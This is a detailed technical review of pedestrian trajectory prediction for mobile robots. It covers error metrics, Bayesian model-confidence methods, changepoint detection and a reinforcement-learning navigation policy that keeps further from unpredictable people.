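The evidence for the new measures is limited. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues demonstrated them on two events, a car cutting in front of another and a car braking abruptly during a turn. They didn't test the measures on pedestrians or count false alarms. The results also depended on the settings; for example, antithesis had lower peaks when the older forecast was made more recently.

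### What averages hide

Suppose a predictor's average error is 0.30 metres for the 449 people who keep walking down the corridor. The 450th turns round just as the forecast begins and walks back at 1.2 metres per second, so the average error for that person is 6.24 metres. The average over all 450 people is 0.31 metres. Predicting the reversal correctly would lower this figure by about a centimetre, which most readers of a results table would ignore. Learning to predict reversals would also do little to reduce the error of a network trained to minimise this average.

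One remedy is to count the large errors separately. Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026) did this in *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, using drone recordings of a junction in Aachen, Germany. Their networks used 1.6 seconds of a pedestrian's track to predict the next 2.4 seconds. They also changed the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. The standard loss was the squared error in each of the two directions on the ground. Their safety-oriented loss multiplied it by 1.2 wherever the error in one direction exceeded a metre.

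A further version of the network also received the time until the pedestrian would collide with each nearby vehicle if both kept moving as they were, and whether the pedestrian was in one of four crossing areas. These are the results for 59,095 test forecasts:

| Network | Average error (m) | Final error (m) | Average error over 1 m | Final error over 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss, positions only | 0.210 | 0.550 | 247 | 7,521 |
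| Safety-oriented loss, positions only | 0.190 | 0.503 | 161 | 6,033 |
| Safety-oriented loss, with vehicles and crossings | 0.184 | 0.491 | 107 | 5,655 |

The new loss reduced the average error by about 10%, but it reduced the number of forecasts with an average error over a metre by 35%. The averages alone don't show most of this benefit, or how common large final errors were. With the standard loss, about one forecast in eight ended more than a metre from the pedestrian, and even with the best network about one in ten did.

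The counts don't translate directly into numbers of people. The researchers started a new forecast every 0.2 seconds along each track, so one person who did something odd could account for dozens of the 247 large average errors. The test set can have contained only about 420 pedestrians. The large errors became rarer but not much smaller. Among final errors above a metre, the mean was 1.58 metres with the new loss and 1.54 with the extra information. Avineri and colleagues chose the one-metre limit and don't present it as a boundary between safe and unsafe. They studied a single junction and did not test whether better forecasts would prevent collisions.

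Counting large errors still leaves out their direction. A forecast that puts a woman half a metre too far from the robot's path is more dangerous than one that puts her half a metre too close, but both have the same displacement error. This may be one reason why average displacement error did not reliably predict how well the robots navigated, or what people thought of them, in the experiment by Stratton and colleagues. They also found that tracks with the same average error varied a great deal. (A robot can track its own errors while it drives and adjust its safety margins accordingly, which a score from old recordings cannot do.)

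### Simple predictors against learned ones

Most researchers test their predictors on ETH and UCY, the two collections of recordings on which constant velocity did so well for Schöller and colleagues. Its average error was 0.39 metres and its final error was 0.83 metres. Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp (2023), in *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving*, got 0.52 and 1.14 metres. Part of the gap may be because Schöller and colleagues included tracks with as few as two future steps, for which errors are naturally smaller.

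Uhlemann and colleagues compared constant velocity with five learned predictors. With 20 guesses each, the most accurate was a network called AgentFormer, with an average error of 0.23 metres. With one guess each, AgentFormer fell to second from last, and none of the networks beat constant velocity. The closest, Trajectron++, had an average error of 0.56 metres and typically took 131 milliseconds to make predictions for a scene, compared with 0.15 milliseconds for constant velocity.

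In *Quantifying the Complexity of Standard Benchmarking Datasets for Long-Term Human Trajectory Prediction*, Hug, Becker and colleagues (2021) grouped tracks by shape after removing differences in speed and direction. Constant velocity was the largest group in every dataset they examined. It made up 93% of the samples in one ETH scene, and 52% even in a scene with a wide variety of movement. These figures exclude slow walkers, whose behaviour is harder to predict. Hug and colleagues warn that in data like these, other kinds of movement can become statistically irrelevant.

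However, Uhlemann and colleagues write that linear walks are only a small fraction of the ETH and UCY data. Both claims can be true if few walks are strictly straight but most are closer to a straight line than to any other common shape. A straight-line forecast would then usually be slightly wrong but seldom very wrong, which fits the errors above.

Schöller and colleagues found that extra information hardly helped their networks on these recordings. Cutting the history of a person's movement to a single step changed a simple network's average error only from 0.42 to 0.41 metres. Supplying the true future positions of the 12 nearest neighbours didn't help either. The researchers concluded that interactions between pedestrians either have little effect on most paths or are too complex to predict.

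In the comparison by Uhlemann and colleagues, the networks were at their biggest disadvantage with people standing still, because they tended to predict that these people would move. Every predictor, including constant velocity, failed in the example examined of a person changing between standing and walking. Constant velocity's good average performance therefore doesn't show that it works for the people whose movements a robot is most likely to mispredict.

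More recent results are more favourable to learned predictors. *TrajEvo* (2025), which used a large language model to evolve prediction rules, found that hand-written rules more complex than constant velocity generally did worse on ETH and UCY. Specialised neural networks did better than its evolved rules, but this comparison counted only the best of 20 guesses.

Al-Tawil, Jung and Al-Hamadi (2026), in *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba*, report an average error of 0.29 metres and a final error of 0.51 metres with a single forecast. Both are well below either set of figures for constant velocity, and the network is small enough to run on a robot's own computer. But they did not test the constant-velocity model themselves, and their illustrations show the best of several sampled forecasts, which is hard to reconcile with a score based on one.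 When a person turns sharply, the network predicts a gentler curve than the person walked. The scores also come from clean, annotated positions, not from the robot's camera.

Better forecasts may not make a robot navigate better, either. In laboratory tests by Poddar and colleagues, a learned predictor making one forecast was slightly more accurate than constant velocity for people walking naturally (an error of 0.36 metres against 0.39), but less accurate than constant velocity for people who ignored the robot or doubled back. When it made 20 forecasts, the learned predictor had the lowest error in all three conditions. Yet the robot kept about the same distance from people and took about as long to reach its goal whichever predictor it used.

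## Checking during an encounter whether the model fits the person

Researchers compute the scores above from finished recordings, too late to help the person who was walking. A robot can make a similar comparison during an encounter. Each time the woman in the corridor takes a step, the robot can calculate how likely that step was under the pedestrian model. After several unlikely steps, it should rely less on its forecast of her path. But it has only a few steps to judge from, and even people who fit the model well sometimes take unlikely steps.

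Most current methods are based on one of two ideas. Fisac and colleagues use a single pedestrian model and continually estimate how far to trust it. *Real-Time Predictive Modeling and Robust Avoidance of Pedestrians with Uncertain, Changing Intentions* (Ferguson, Luders and colleagues, 2014) presents a method that stores several walking patterns and tries to detect when a person switches from one to another.

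### A pedestrian with a destination

In the model that Fisac and colleagues use, a person is heading for a goal *g* and prefers short routes. From position *x*, the person can take a step *u* in any direction or stay put. Each option has a value:

*Q*(*x*, *u*) = −|*u*| − |*x* + *u* − *g*|

This is the length of the step plus the distance that would remain, with a minus sign so that shorter routes score higher. The model then turns the values into probabilities:

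*P*(*u* | *x*; *β*) = exp(*βQ*(*x*, *u*)) / Σ exp(*βQ*(*x*, *u*′))

The sum runs over all the options. The coefficient *β* sets how strongly the person favours the better ones. If *β* is zero, every option is equally likely, and when it is large, nearly all the probability goes to the most direct route.

Suppose a person's goal is five metres straight ahead and each step is one metre long. A step forward has a value of −5 and a step to the side −6.1. A step forward is then about 59,000 times as likely as a step to the side when *β* = 10, but only 1.06 times as likely when *β* = 0.05.

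The formula gives standing still a value of −5, the same as a step towards the goal, because standing still carries no penalty and leaves five metres to go. A woman who stops in front of the robot therefore fits this model well, although a constant-velocity forecast would be badly wrong about her position.

Fisac and colleagues treat this coefficient, *β*, as confidence in the model rather than as the person's rationality. They estimate only *β* during the encounter because a few seconds of walking provide too little data to rebuild the whole model.

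### Updating model confidence

The robot cannot observe *β* directly. Its software keeps a list of about ten possible values and a probability *b*(*β*) for each. After every observed step it applies Bayes' rule:

*b*<sub>new</sub>(*β*) = *P*(*u* | *x*; *β*) *b*(*β*) / Σ *P*(*u* | *x*; *β*′) *b*(*β*′)

A value of *β* gains probability if it made the observed step likely and loses probability if it did not.

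The arithmetic is easier to follow with two hypotheses and five possible headings. If the model fits the woman in the corridor, she heads for her goal with probability 0.9 and takes each of the other four headings with probability 0.025. If it does not fit, all five headings have probability 0.2. The robot starts with a probability of 0.9 that the model fits. After one step off the goal heading, this becomes

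(0.9 × 0.025) / (0.9 × 0.025 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.53

The table continues the example with another step off the goal heading and then two steps towards the goal. The last two columns are the robot's predictions for her next step, averaged over the two hypotheses.

| Observed step | Probability that the model fits | Next step towards the goal | Next step on each other heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
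| Off goal | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Off goal | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Towards goal | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Towards goal | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.07 |

If one of the other headings leads into the robot's path, the probability that the person takes it rises from 4% to 18% in two steps. Confidence also falls faster than it recovers. In this example, a step off the goal heading divides the odds that the model fits by 8, while a step towards the goal multiplies them by 4.5.

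Used on its own, Bayes' rule gives old evidence too much weight. If the woman had first taken 20 steps towards her goal, it would take 16 steps off it to bring the probability below one half. Fisac and colleagues therefore let the probabilities drift slowly back towards equality between observations. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, give an explicit formula for a similar adjustment, which mixes in a little of the starting probability *b*<sub>0</sub> before each update:

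*b*<sub>before</sub> = (1 − *ε*) *b*<sub>after last step</sub> + *εb*<sub>0</sub>

With *ε* = 0.05, three steps off the goal heading are enough, instead of 16. The mixing also raises a low confidence slightly at every step, so past behaviour, whether odd or ordinary, gradually loses its effect on the robot's confidence.

The time step also matters, because the rule treats every observation as separate evidence. Fisac and colleagues used a motion-capture system that measured positions about 235 times a second. A robot that updated at that rate would count a single sidestep dozens of times.

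### From confidence to a path for the robot

To predict several seconds ahead, the software applies the model repeatedly, spreading probability from each place the person might be to the places they could reach next. It averages the results over the possible values of *β*. The prediction is concentrated in a narrow region pointing at the goal when confidence is high, and spreads out around the person as confidence falls.

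Fisac and colleagues planned paths for a small quadcopter. For each point on a possible path, the planner adds up the probability that the person will be close enough for a collision. The person is close enough if the point falls inside a square 0.3 metres wide around them, enlarged by the furthest the quadcopter could stray from its planned path. The researchers calculate this distance in advance, assuming the worst disturbances within set limits. The planner rejects the path if the probability of a collision exceeds 1% at any point.

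The calculation supports a weaker guarantee than the paper's claim that paths are free of collisions "with arbitrarily high probability". The planner checks the risk only at the path's riskiest point, which can be lower than the risk over the whole path. A path with ten points at 0.9% each would pass, although its total risk could be from 0.9% to 9%, depending on how much the ten risks overlap. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation is optimistic. They argue that constant replanning makes up for it, which is plausible, but they don't prove it. The guarantee also holds only if the predicted probabilities are right.

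The researchers tested the planner by replaying their 48 recorded walks around a simulated quadcopter with a top speed of 0.25 metres per second in each direction. They compared the adaptive version with two others, one with *β* fixed at 10 and one with it fixed at 0.05. When people walked straight to a goal on the robot's list, all three kept similar distances. When people walked round the spill, the adaptive version almost always kept a safe distance and reached its own goal soonest, while both fixed versions came closer to the person. When people walked to a goal that was not on the list, the distances were again similar, but the adaptive version was several seconds faster. The team also flew a real quadcopter, a Crazyflie 2.0, around a person, but reported measurements only for the simulated flights.

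The version with permanently low confidence came closer to people at the spill, which is surprising because wider predictions ought to make a robot more careful. The paper doesn't explain this. One possible reason is that a very wide prediction puts little probability in any one place. The flying area was 3.66 metres square, so a prediction spread evenly over it would put only 0.7% of the probability in a square 0.3 metres wide. That is below the 1% limit, although a square 7 centimetres wider would reach it. Designers therefore can't assume that lower confidence always makes a robot keep further away.

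### People who react to the robot

The model assumes that people do not react to the robot. Fisac and colleagues consider this realistic for a light drone that tries not to disturb anyone, and an advantage is that the robot never counts on people to make room. Their main test could not reveal any drawbacks of the assumption, because a recorded person cannot react to a simulated quadcopter. If a woman in the corridor steps aside for the robot, however, she leaves the direct route to her goal, and the robot's confidence in its model falls as a result.

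Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues (2018) relied on this effect in *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance*, which extended the method to two quadcopters flying around two people. They did not model how the people would affect one another. They hypothesised that whenever such effects mattered, confidence in the model would fall and the predictions would widen enough to cover them.

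This can make a robot much too cautious, as Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) found in simulated driving for *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*. Their robot car merged into a roundabout alongside another car, whose driver might give way or expect the robot to do so. The software estimated the driver's role together with *β*, and a safety controller took over when a collision threatened. When the researchers switched to a model in which drivers ignore the robot, confidence stayed low even with a cooperative driver. On their measure of how often the safety controller took over, this version scored 24.7, compared with 4.7 for the model that included reactions. A controller that guarded against everything the driver could physically do scored 23.3, so estimating confidence in the wrong model made the robot no less cautious than worst-case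 planning did.

Tian and colleagues also tested a robot car that kept drivers' reactions in its model but trusted the model completely. It collided with a distracted driver in 25% of encounters, compared with none when it estimated its confidence in the model. Estimating confidence can protect people when the model is wrong about them, but the robot will be cautious with nearly everyone if the model is usually wrong.

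### Neural predictors and groups of people

The same idea works with a neural network in place of the goal-directed model. Nakamura and Bansal used Trajectron++, one of the learned predictors described earlier, to forecast the movements of another car. The network outputs an average action and a variance, and they divided the variance by *β*. At *β* = 1 the forecast is unchanged, and at 0.03, the lowest value they used, the standard deviation is nearly six times as large.

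In one recorded scene, a driver made a U-turn from the far lane, while the network predicted that the car would stay put or move slowly. The confidence estimate dropped sharply as the turn began and recovered once the predictions improved. A simulated robot car approaching at 21 metres per second detected the danger 52 metres before the stop line and stopped in time. Without this estimate, it detected the danger at 10 metres and crashed. The researchers tested only two scenes and tuned the lowest *β* by hand on both, so the result shows that the method can help but not how often it does.

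*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct successor to the quadcopter planner. Its software estimates each person's goal and *β* together. It simulates 8,192 possible walks for each person on a graphics processor and counts where they end up. A ten-step prediction for one person takes 8 milliseconds. The paper reports a 300-fold speedup over uncompiled code on an ordinary processor. Compiled code on the same processor took 229 milliseconds, about 29 times as long as the new method.

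Lu and colleagues drove a robot at up to 1.1 metres per second in a room with up to five people. At first the robot was too cautious, because the predictions for several people together filled most of the free space. The researchers solved this by ruling out fast movement for anyone the camera detected as standing still. But the predictions then no longer allow for a standing person suddenly walking off, at least until the camera detects the movement.

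They also report near-misses, without saying how many, and attribute them to tracking errors and to people who did not fit the model. Their planner heavily penalised paths only when the probability of a collision reached 10%, a much looser limit than the original 1%. People often adjusted their walking to the robot, which the model still doesn't account for.

### Looking for a switch between patterns

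Changepoint-DPGP, the algorithm by Ferguson and colleagues, first groups recorded walks that follow similar routes. At a pedestrian crossing, the walks in one group might continue along the pavement, while those in another might turn onto the crossing. The algorithm then fits a Gaussian process to each group. This is a statistical model that estimates the walking velocity at every point on the ground and the uncertainty of that estimate.

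During an encounter, the algorithm compares a person's most recent positions, usually 10 to 20 of them, with each stored pattern. It also fits a fresh pattern to those *m* positions alone and calculates

*L* = (1/*m*) [log *P*(positions | fresh pattern) − log *P*(positions | stored pattern)]

If *L* rises well above its earlier average, the stored pattern no longer fits the person's movement. The algorithm keeps a list of the patterns that still fit. When the new list shares no patterns with the previous one, the algorithm treats this as a change in the person's intention and resets the patterns' probabilities.

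If no stored pattern fits, the algorithm treats the behaviour as new. It predicts that the person will continue at their current velocity, and after the walk it stores the whole track as an additional pattern. This is the main difference from the method of Fisac and colleagues, whose robot would become cautious around every person who avoided the spill. Changepoint-DPGP could learn the detour from the first person and predict it for the next.

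Ferguson and colleagues tested this at a crossing with four possible routes. They trained the algorithm on five recorded walks along each of three routes and tested it on five walks along the fourth, which split from a familiar route after about nine seconds. The prediction error was 62% lower than with DPGP, the same model without change detection. The paper doesn't show how much of this improvement came from learning the new route and how much from the constant-velocity forecast.

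In another five walks, the pedestrian started to cross and turned back after 18 seconds. At first, both versions gave the correct route a probability of almost zero. Changepoint-DPGP recovered, but DPGP kept making poor predictions because it gave weight to the entire walk. Fading solves this problem in the Bayesian method. The tests covered few walks at a single crossing, so they show that the algorithm can work but not how reliable it is among the public.

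Learning a route also takes time. In one test, a small wheeled robot replaced the pedestrian and drove repeated laps of an unfamiliar route. The algorithm detected the new behaviour 8 seconds into the run, had stored the route by 85 seconds, and was predicting it with confidence by 97 seconds. A new pattern that appears in a four-second encounter can therefore help only with later pedestrians.

### Detection delay

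Any detector needs evidence before it can react, and waiting for more makes it slower but more reliable. In the example with five headings, suppose a robot raises an alarm after two steps in a row off the goal heading. If the model does not fit the person, the alarm comes after 2.8 steps on average. But a person who fits the model has a 16% chance of triggering it during a 20-step walk. Requiring three such steps in a row cuts this chance to 1.6% but raises the average delay to 4.8 steps. At 0.4 seconds a step, the robot and the woman in the corridor get about 1.2 metres closer during the extra two steps.

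Statisticians often manage this trade-off with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

*S*<sub>t</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>t−1</sub> + ln(*g*(*e*<sub>t</sub>)/*f*(*e*<sub>t</sub>)))

Here *e*<sub>t</sub> is the latest prediction error, *f* is the probability density of such an error under normal conditions, and *g* is its density after a change. The detector raises an alarm when *S* reaches a threshold. Because *S* cannot fall below zero, a long period of ordinary walking does not delay the alarm.

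*Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) used a version of CUSUM to monitor forecasts for driverless cars. The detector took 8.2 steps to detect a change when it had the exact distribution of errors after the change, and 12.4 steps when it had no information about that distribution. The false alarm rate was about 3.5% in both cases, which by the paper's definition means about one false alarm every 29 steps.

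At 0.4 seconds a step, those delays would be 3.3 and 5 seconds, and the woman in the corridor would meet the robot in 4 seconds. The comparison is rough because Guo and Su deliberately tested subtle changes in how vehicles move. A person who turns round should be much easier to detect, since the error of a constant-velocity forecast then grows by 2.4 metres every second.

The choice of error measure also affects how soon a robot can tell whether the model fits the person. A robot can't calculate the average error of a 4.8-second forecast until 4.8 seconds have passed. To react during a short encounter, it has to check the first step or two of each forecast.

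### False alarms

When a behaviour is rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if the detector is accurate. The rate on the Eindhoven landing was one reversal per 450 people, so among 45,000 people, 100 would turn round. A hypothetical detector that catches 95% of reversals and raises a false alarm for 5% of everyone else would catch 95 of them, but it would also raise 2,245 false alarms for the other 44,900 people. Only 95 of its 2,340 alarms, about 4%, would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.2%.

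Existing detectors have false-positive rates well above the hypothetical 5%. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) tests a detector set to catch 95% of changes in driving data. Its false-positive rate was 24% on highways, 31% in mixed city traffic and 39% in dense, unstructured traffic. Guo and Su rated areas with many pedestrians among the hardest to monitor. If a detector of reversals had a false-positive rate of 24%, fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms would be correct.

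The calculation slightly understates how often alarms are correct, because it counts only those for people who turn round. Some of the other alarms would be for people who stopped or swerved, whose movements the robot would also have predicted wrongly. The effect of the remaining false alarms depends on how the robot responds. If it makes an emergency stop each time, it will hardly be able to work in a busy building. The Bayesian method avoids all-or-nothing alarms. A small drop in confidence widens its predictions only slightly, so a mistake may cause no more than a short detour.

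## Scoring each pedestrian in a learned navigation policy

The methods above compare a person's movements with an explicit forecast, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning does not make one. Its implicit model of people comes from the simulated pedestrians in its training. Pohland and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, therefore trained a second network to score how unpredictable each person is, based on how far their movement departs from that of the simulated pedestrians. The robot keeps further away from people with high scores.

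### The policy they modified

Pohland and colleagues started with SARL (socially attentive reinforcement learning), which comes from *Crowd-Robot Interaction* by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018). SARL's network estimates the robot's future reward from the positions and velocities of everyone nearby. It weights each person by their likely effect on the robot, so someone about to cross the robot's path can count for more than someone closer.

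In the Berkeley version, the robot can stop or move at one of five speeds in any of 16 directions, which gives it 81 possible movements. To compare them, the software works out where the robot and the people would be a quarter of a second after each one.

SARL reached its goal in 99% of 500 test runs among ORCA pedestrians who avoided the robot, the kind it trained with. It does worse when people are less cooperative. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation*, tested it among 20 ORCA pedestrians who only sometimes reacted to a robot in view. It succeeded in 88% of runs when the average chance of a reaction was 0.7, and in 73% when it was 0.3.

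### Training with noisy pedestrians

The first change was to the training crowd. Each simulated pedestrian has a deviation value *ρ*, fixed for the whole episode, and moves at every time step with the velocity

*a* = (1 − *ρ*) *a*<sub>ORCA</sub> + *ρa*<sub>random</sub>

Here *a*<sub>ORCA</sub> is the velocity that ORCA would choose, and *a*<sub>random</sub> is a new random velocity that averages zero. Pohland and colleagues call this noisy ORCA. If *ρ* is 0, the pedestrian follows ordinary ORCA. A pedestrian with a preferred speed of 1 metre per second and a *ρ* of 0.5 heads for the goal at about half that speed. The random part has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second in each direction and changes four times a second. The researchers let these pedestrians walk into others because real people sometimes do.

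The robot had trouble learning from such a crowd because the noise hid the regular patterns in ORCA. The researchers therefore began with ordinary ORCA pedestrians and raised the maximum *ρ* by 0.1 every 2,000 episodes, reaching 0.5 for the last 2,000 of the 12,000 episodes. They drew each pedestrian's *ρ* uniformly between zero and the current maximum.

### Estimating the deviation value

Real people have no *ρ*, so the robot has to estimate one from each person's track. A separate network makes the estimate from the person's speed and acceleration over the last 20 time steps, or five seconds. Pohland and colleagues trained it on simulated pedestrians whose *ρ* they knew. Its estimates had a standard deviation of around 0.1 with the full five seconds and were less accurate with shorter tracks. The woman in the corridor would reach the robot after four seconds, before the network had a full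 track of her.

While training the rest of the policy, the researchers gave it the true *ρ* instead of the estimate, so that it would learn how to use *ρ* without picking up other peculiarities of noisy pedestrians.

The score is supposed to detect any departure from ORCA, although the network learned only from random noise. It gave high scores to people who walked straight through a crowd, probably because they kept a steady speed, which is rare for an ORCA pedestrian in a crowd. But the network receives no information about who else is nearby, so it could confuse these people with ORCA pedestrians who keep a steady speed because their corridor is empty.

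Each training pedestrian's noise level stayed constant throughout an episode, so the network also had no examples of sudden changes, such as a person who walks normally for five seconds and then turns round.

### A discomfort distance for each person

The last change tells the robot what to do with the score. The reward includes a discomfort distance, and the robot loses points whenever the gap between it and a person is smaller than this. In the unmodified reward the distance was 0.1 metres for everyone. Pohland and colleagues replaced it with a distance for each person, in metres:

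*d* = *ρ* + 0.2

If the gap *g* is smaller than *d*, the penalty at each time step is 0.125 × (*d* − *g*).

Suppose the robot is half a metre from someone. If that person's *ρ* is 0, the discomfort distance is 0.2 metres and there is no penalty. If it is 0.5, the distance is 0.7 metres and the penalty is 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.025 per time step, or 0.1 per second. The penalty for a collision is 0.25, so staying at this gap for two and a half seconds is penalised as much as hitting the person, ignoring the policy's discounting of later rewards. An error of 0.1 in the score would move the discomfort distance by 10 centimetres.

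Each pedestrian adds a separate penalty, so the robot can keep far from one person and still pass close to the next. Some earlier learned methods instead switched the robot to a slower policy when anyone nearby was unpredictable, or drew zones around people based on their apparent age.

### The test in 100 scenarios

To test the policy on unfamiliar behaviour, Pohland and colleagues ran 100 randomised scenarios with up to 20 pedestrians. The robot either crossed a stream of people, moved against one, or moved among people with random destinations. Each pedestrian followed one of three models, chosen at random: ORCA, an older learned collision-avoidance policy called CADRL, or a linear model in which the pedestrian heads straight for the goal without avoiding anyone. None of the models had added noise.

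The pedestrians in *Stranger Danger* (2023) are less realistic than the paper claims. In the released code, they are discs between 0.4 and 1.6 metres across, with preferred speeds from 0.5 to 2 metres per second.

The study was an ablation, a comparison of versions that differ by one component at a time. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above it.

| Version | Success | Trials with a collision | Total collisions | Time in personal space | Same, hardest 10% | Same, hardest 5% |
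|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SARL | 74% | 26% | 153 | 17.0% | 47.6% | 55.2% |
| With noisy training | 85% | 13% | 39 | 13.5% | 38.5% | 42.7% |
| With the score added | 75% | 20% | 84 | 13.1% | 38.2% | 42.9% |
| With the adaptive distance | 87% | 11% | 28 | 10.8% | 31.3% | 36.1% |

On average, the full policy took 1.39 times the shortest possible time to reach its goal, compared with 1.40 for SARL. A robot that followed ORCA itself was faster, at 1.09, but it had 156 collisions and spent 31% of its time in people's personal space.

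The last two columns are averages over the worst 10% and 5% of trials, a measure called conditional value at risk. In SARL's worst 5% of trials, the robot spent more than half its time in somebody's personal space. But there were only 100 trials, so the worst 5% is five trials. The released code also picks the worst trials separately for each version and each measure, so different rows may cover different scenarios.

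The paper's main result is an 82% reduction in collisions, from 153 with SARL to 28 with the full policy. The number of trials with any collision fell by 58%, from 26 to 11. The two reductions differ because a trial continued after a collision. In trials with at least one collision, SARL averaged nearly six, compared with about two and a half for the full policy. The paper defines its total as all collisions between the robot and any pedestrian, which leaves unclear whether a contact lasting several time steps counts more than once.

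### What each change contributed

Noisy training accounts for 114 of the 125 collisions avoided, even though nobody in the test moved with random noise. Pohland and colleagues conclude that even unrealistic variety in training can prepare a policy for more realistic behaviour. But from watching some of the trials, they judged that the robot had become too cautious with everyone, including predictable people. In the slowest 10% of trials, it took 2.11 times the shortest possible time, up from 1.92 for SARL.

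Adding the score without changing the reward more than doubled the collisions, from 39 to 84. The researchers suggest that the policy learned misleading patterns about how *ρ* relates to noisy pedestrians, which did not hold for the other models. The unchanged reward may also have contributed, because it set the same discomfort distance for everybody and so gave the policy no direct incentive to keep further from people with high scores.

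With the adaptive distance, collisions fell to 28. The full policy had collisions in 11 trials, compared with 13 for noisy training alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Its advantage is clearer in the hard cases. The slowest 10% of trials took 1.77 times the shortest possible time instead of 2.11, and the time in personal space in the hardest 10% fell from 38.5% to 31.3%. Some of this reduction in time in personal space is expected, since the new reward penalises the robot for coming close.

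*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* reports a similar pattern. Adding estimates of the error in predicting each person's movement reduced collisions only from 7.3% to 5.9% of runs. Collisions fell further when training also limited how far the robot could intrude on the areas marked out by those estimates.

The ablation doesn't show that scoring individuals is better than keeping further away from everybody. Even for a perfectly predictable person, the adaptive distance is 0.2 metres, twice the old one. By the end of training, the average pedestrian had a *ρ* of 0.25 and therefore a discomfort distance of 0.45 metres. The last row of the table combines a larger distance for everyone with a distance that varies from person to person.

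Pohland and colleagues compared their policy with fixed distances in 500 trials among noisy ORCA pedestrians. SARL often collided with a distance of zero, and often ran out of time with more than 0.1 metres because it was too cautious. It did well with 0.1 metres until the maximum *ρ* exceeded 0.3. The adaptive policy had the best success rate at every level of noise. But the fixed-distance policies were standard SARL, without noisy training. Pohland and colleagues did not compare their policy with one that had noisy training and a fixed distance of, say, 0.3 or 0.45 metres.

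Training also involves chance, and the instructions released with the code describe training one network for each version. Another training run might therefore change the size of the gaps between rows, or even their order.

### Trials with a TurtleBot

Pohland and colleagues also ran SARL and their full policy on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled research robot, with a single forward-facing colour-and-depth camera. A standard image-recognition network detected people, and tracking software estimated their velocities. When someone left the camera's view, the software briefly continued to update their position as if they were still walking at the same velocity.

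In the familiar situations, people crossed the robot's path, passed it or were overtaken by it. In the unfamiliar ones, a person stood still or stopped walking, which the ORCA pedestrians in training never did. The two policies behaved similarly around people who walked normally, but the full policy identified those who stood still or stopped as unpredictable and kept a larger distance from them than SARL did.

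This is encouraging, since the score network had no training examples of standing people either. It is also a little fortunate, because a network trained to estimate noise has no built-in rule for giving unfamiliar movement a high score, and it could have scored a motionless person as having no noise. The trials also suggest that the possible confusion over steady walkers caused no obvious trouble. The paper describes the robot's behaviour but doesn't report distances or the number of runs, so the size of the effect is unclear.

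The researchers didn't test the physical robot with people moving haphazardly, such as by zigzagging, because its image processing was too slow and its camera's view too narrow for it to respond in time. The most erratic behaviour in the study therefore appears only in simulation.

The researchers name two other limitations. ORCA is a simple model of walking, so they suggest training with other models and testing on more varied behaviour. Keeping away from people also requires space. In the simulated training, the robot and each pedestrian are 0.6 metres wide. To pass each other, they need a total width of 1.4 metres, including their bodies and the gap, if the pedestrian has a *ρ* of 0, and 1.9 metres if it is 0.5. A corridor 1.6 metres wide has no room for the larger gap, and the researchers suggest that changing speed might work better there.

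The paper reports improvements in comfort, which it computed from the distance between the robot and simulated people. Nobody who met the TurtleBot rated how comfortable or safe they felt.

### Scoring whether people give way

More recent systems also score each person, but mostly on how readily that person makes room. This differs from predictability, since someone who never gives way can still be easy to predict.

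Chen, Taketsugu and Ukita (2026), in *PRISM*, simulated ORCA pedestrians whose style ranged from 0, aggressive, to 1, cautious. An aggressive pedestrian considered possible collisions only 2 seconds ahead and noticed others within 2 metres. For a cautious one the figures were 10 seconds and 10 metres. A network estimated each person's style from three seconds of their track and the tracks of those around them. The navigation policy received a summary of this estimate in eight numbers, together with a confidence score that falls when the estimate keeps changing. (A wrong estimate that stays constant would still get high confidence.)

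PRISM collided in 12% of 500 simulated runs, compared with 19% for the same policy without the style estimates. Unlike in the Berkeley ablation, the additional information seems to have helped without a change to the reward. One possible reason is that a person's readiness to give way directly affects whether the robot hits them, so the existing collision penalty may have been enough for the policy to learn to use the estimates.

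But the estimates were poor. Their average error was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, while guessing 0.5 for everyone would give an error of 0.25 if styles were spread evenly over that scale. Collisions with furniture also fell, from 6% to 4% of runs, which a better understanding of people doesn't obviously explain. Chen, Taketsugu and Ukita acknowledge that they did not repeat the training with different random starts or test the policy with the true styles. Either test would help show whether the scores caused the improvement. They also used exact positions from the simulator and have not yet tried the method on recordings of real people.

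Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds*, use a network to classify each pedestrian as cooperative or uncooperative. The planner keeps a larger safety distance from the uncooperative ones, and the labels also affect how many steps ahead it plans. In simulations with ten pedestrians of each type, the robot reached its goal in 96.4% of runs and collided in 2.8%. The best competing method, GST-RL, reached the goal in 89.6% and collided in 5.6%.

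When all 20 pedestrians were uncooperative, however, the new method collided slightly more often than GST-RL, in 11.6% of runs against 10.0%. In every type of crowd, it was also within the safety distance used for scoring about twice as much of the time as GST-RL. Shi and colleagues have not yet published an ablation, so how much the labels contribute is unknown.

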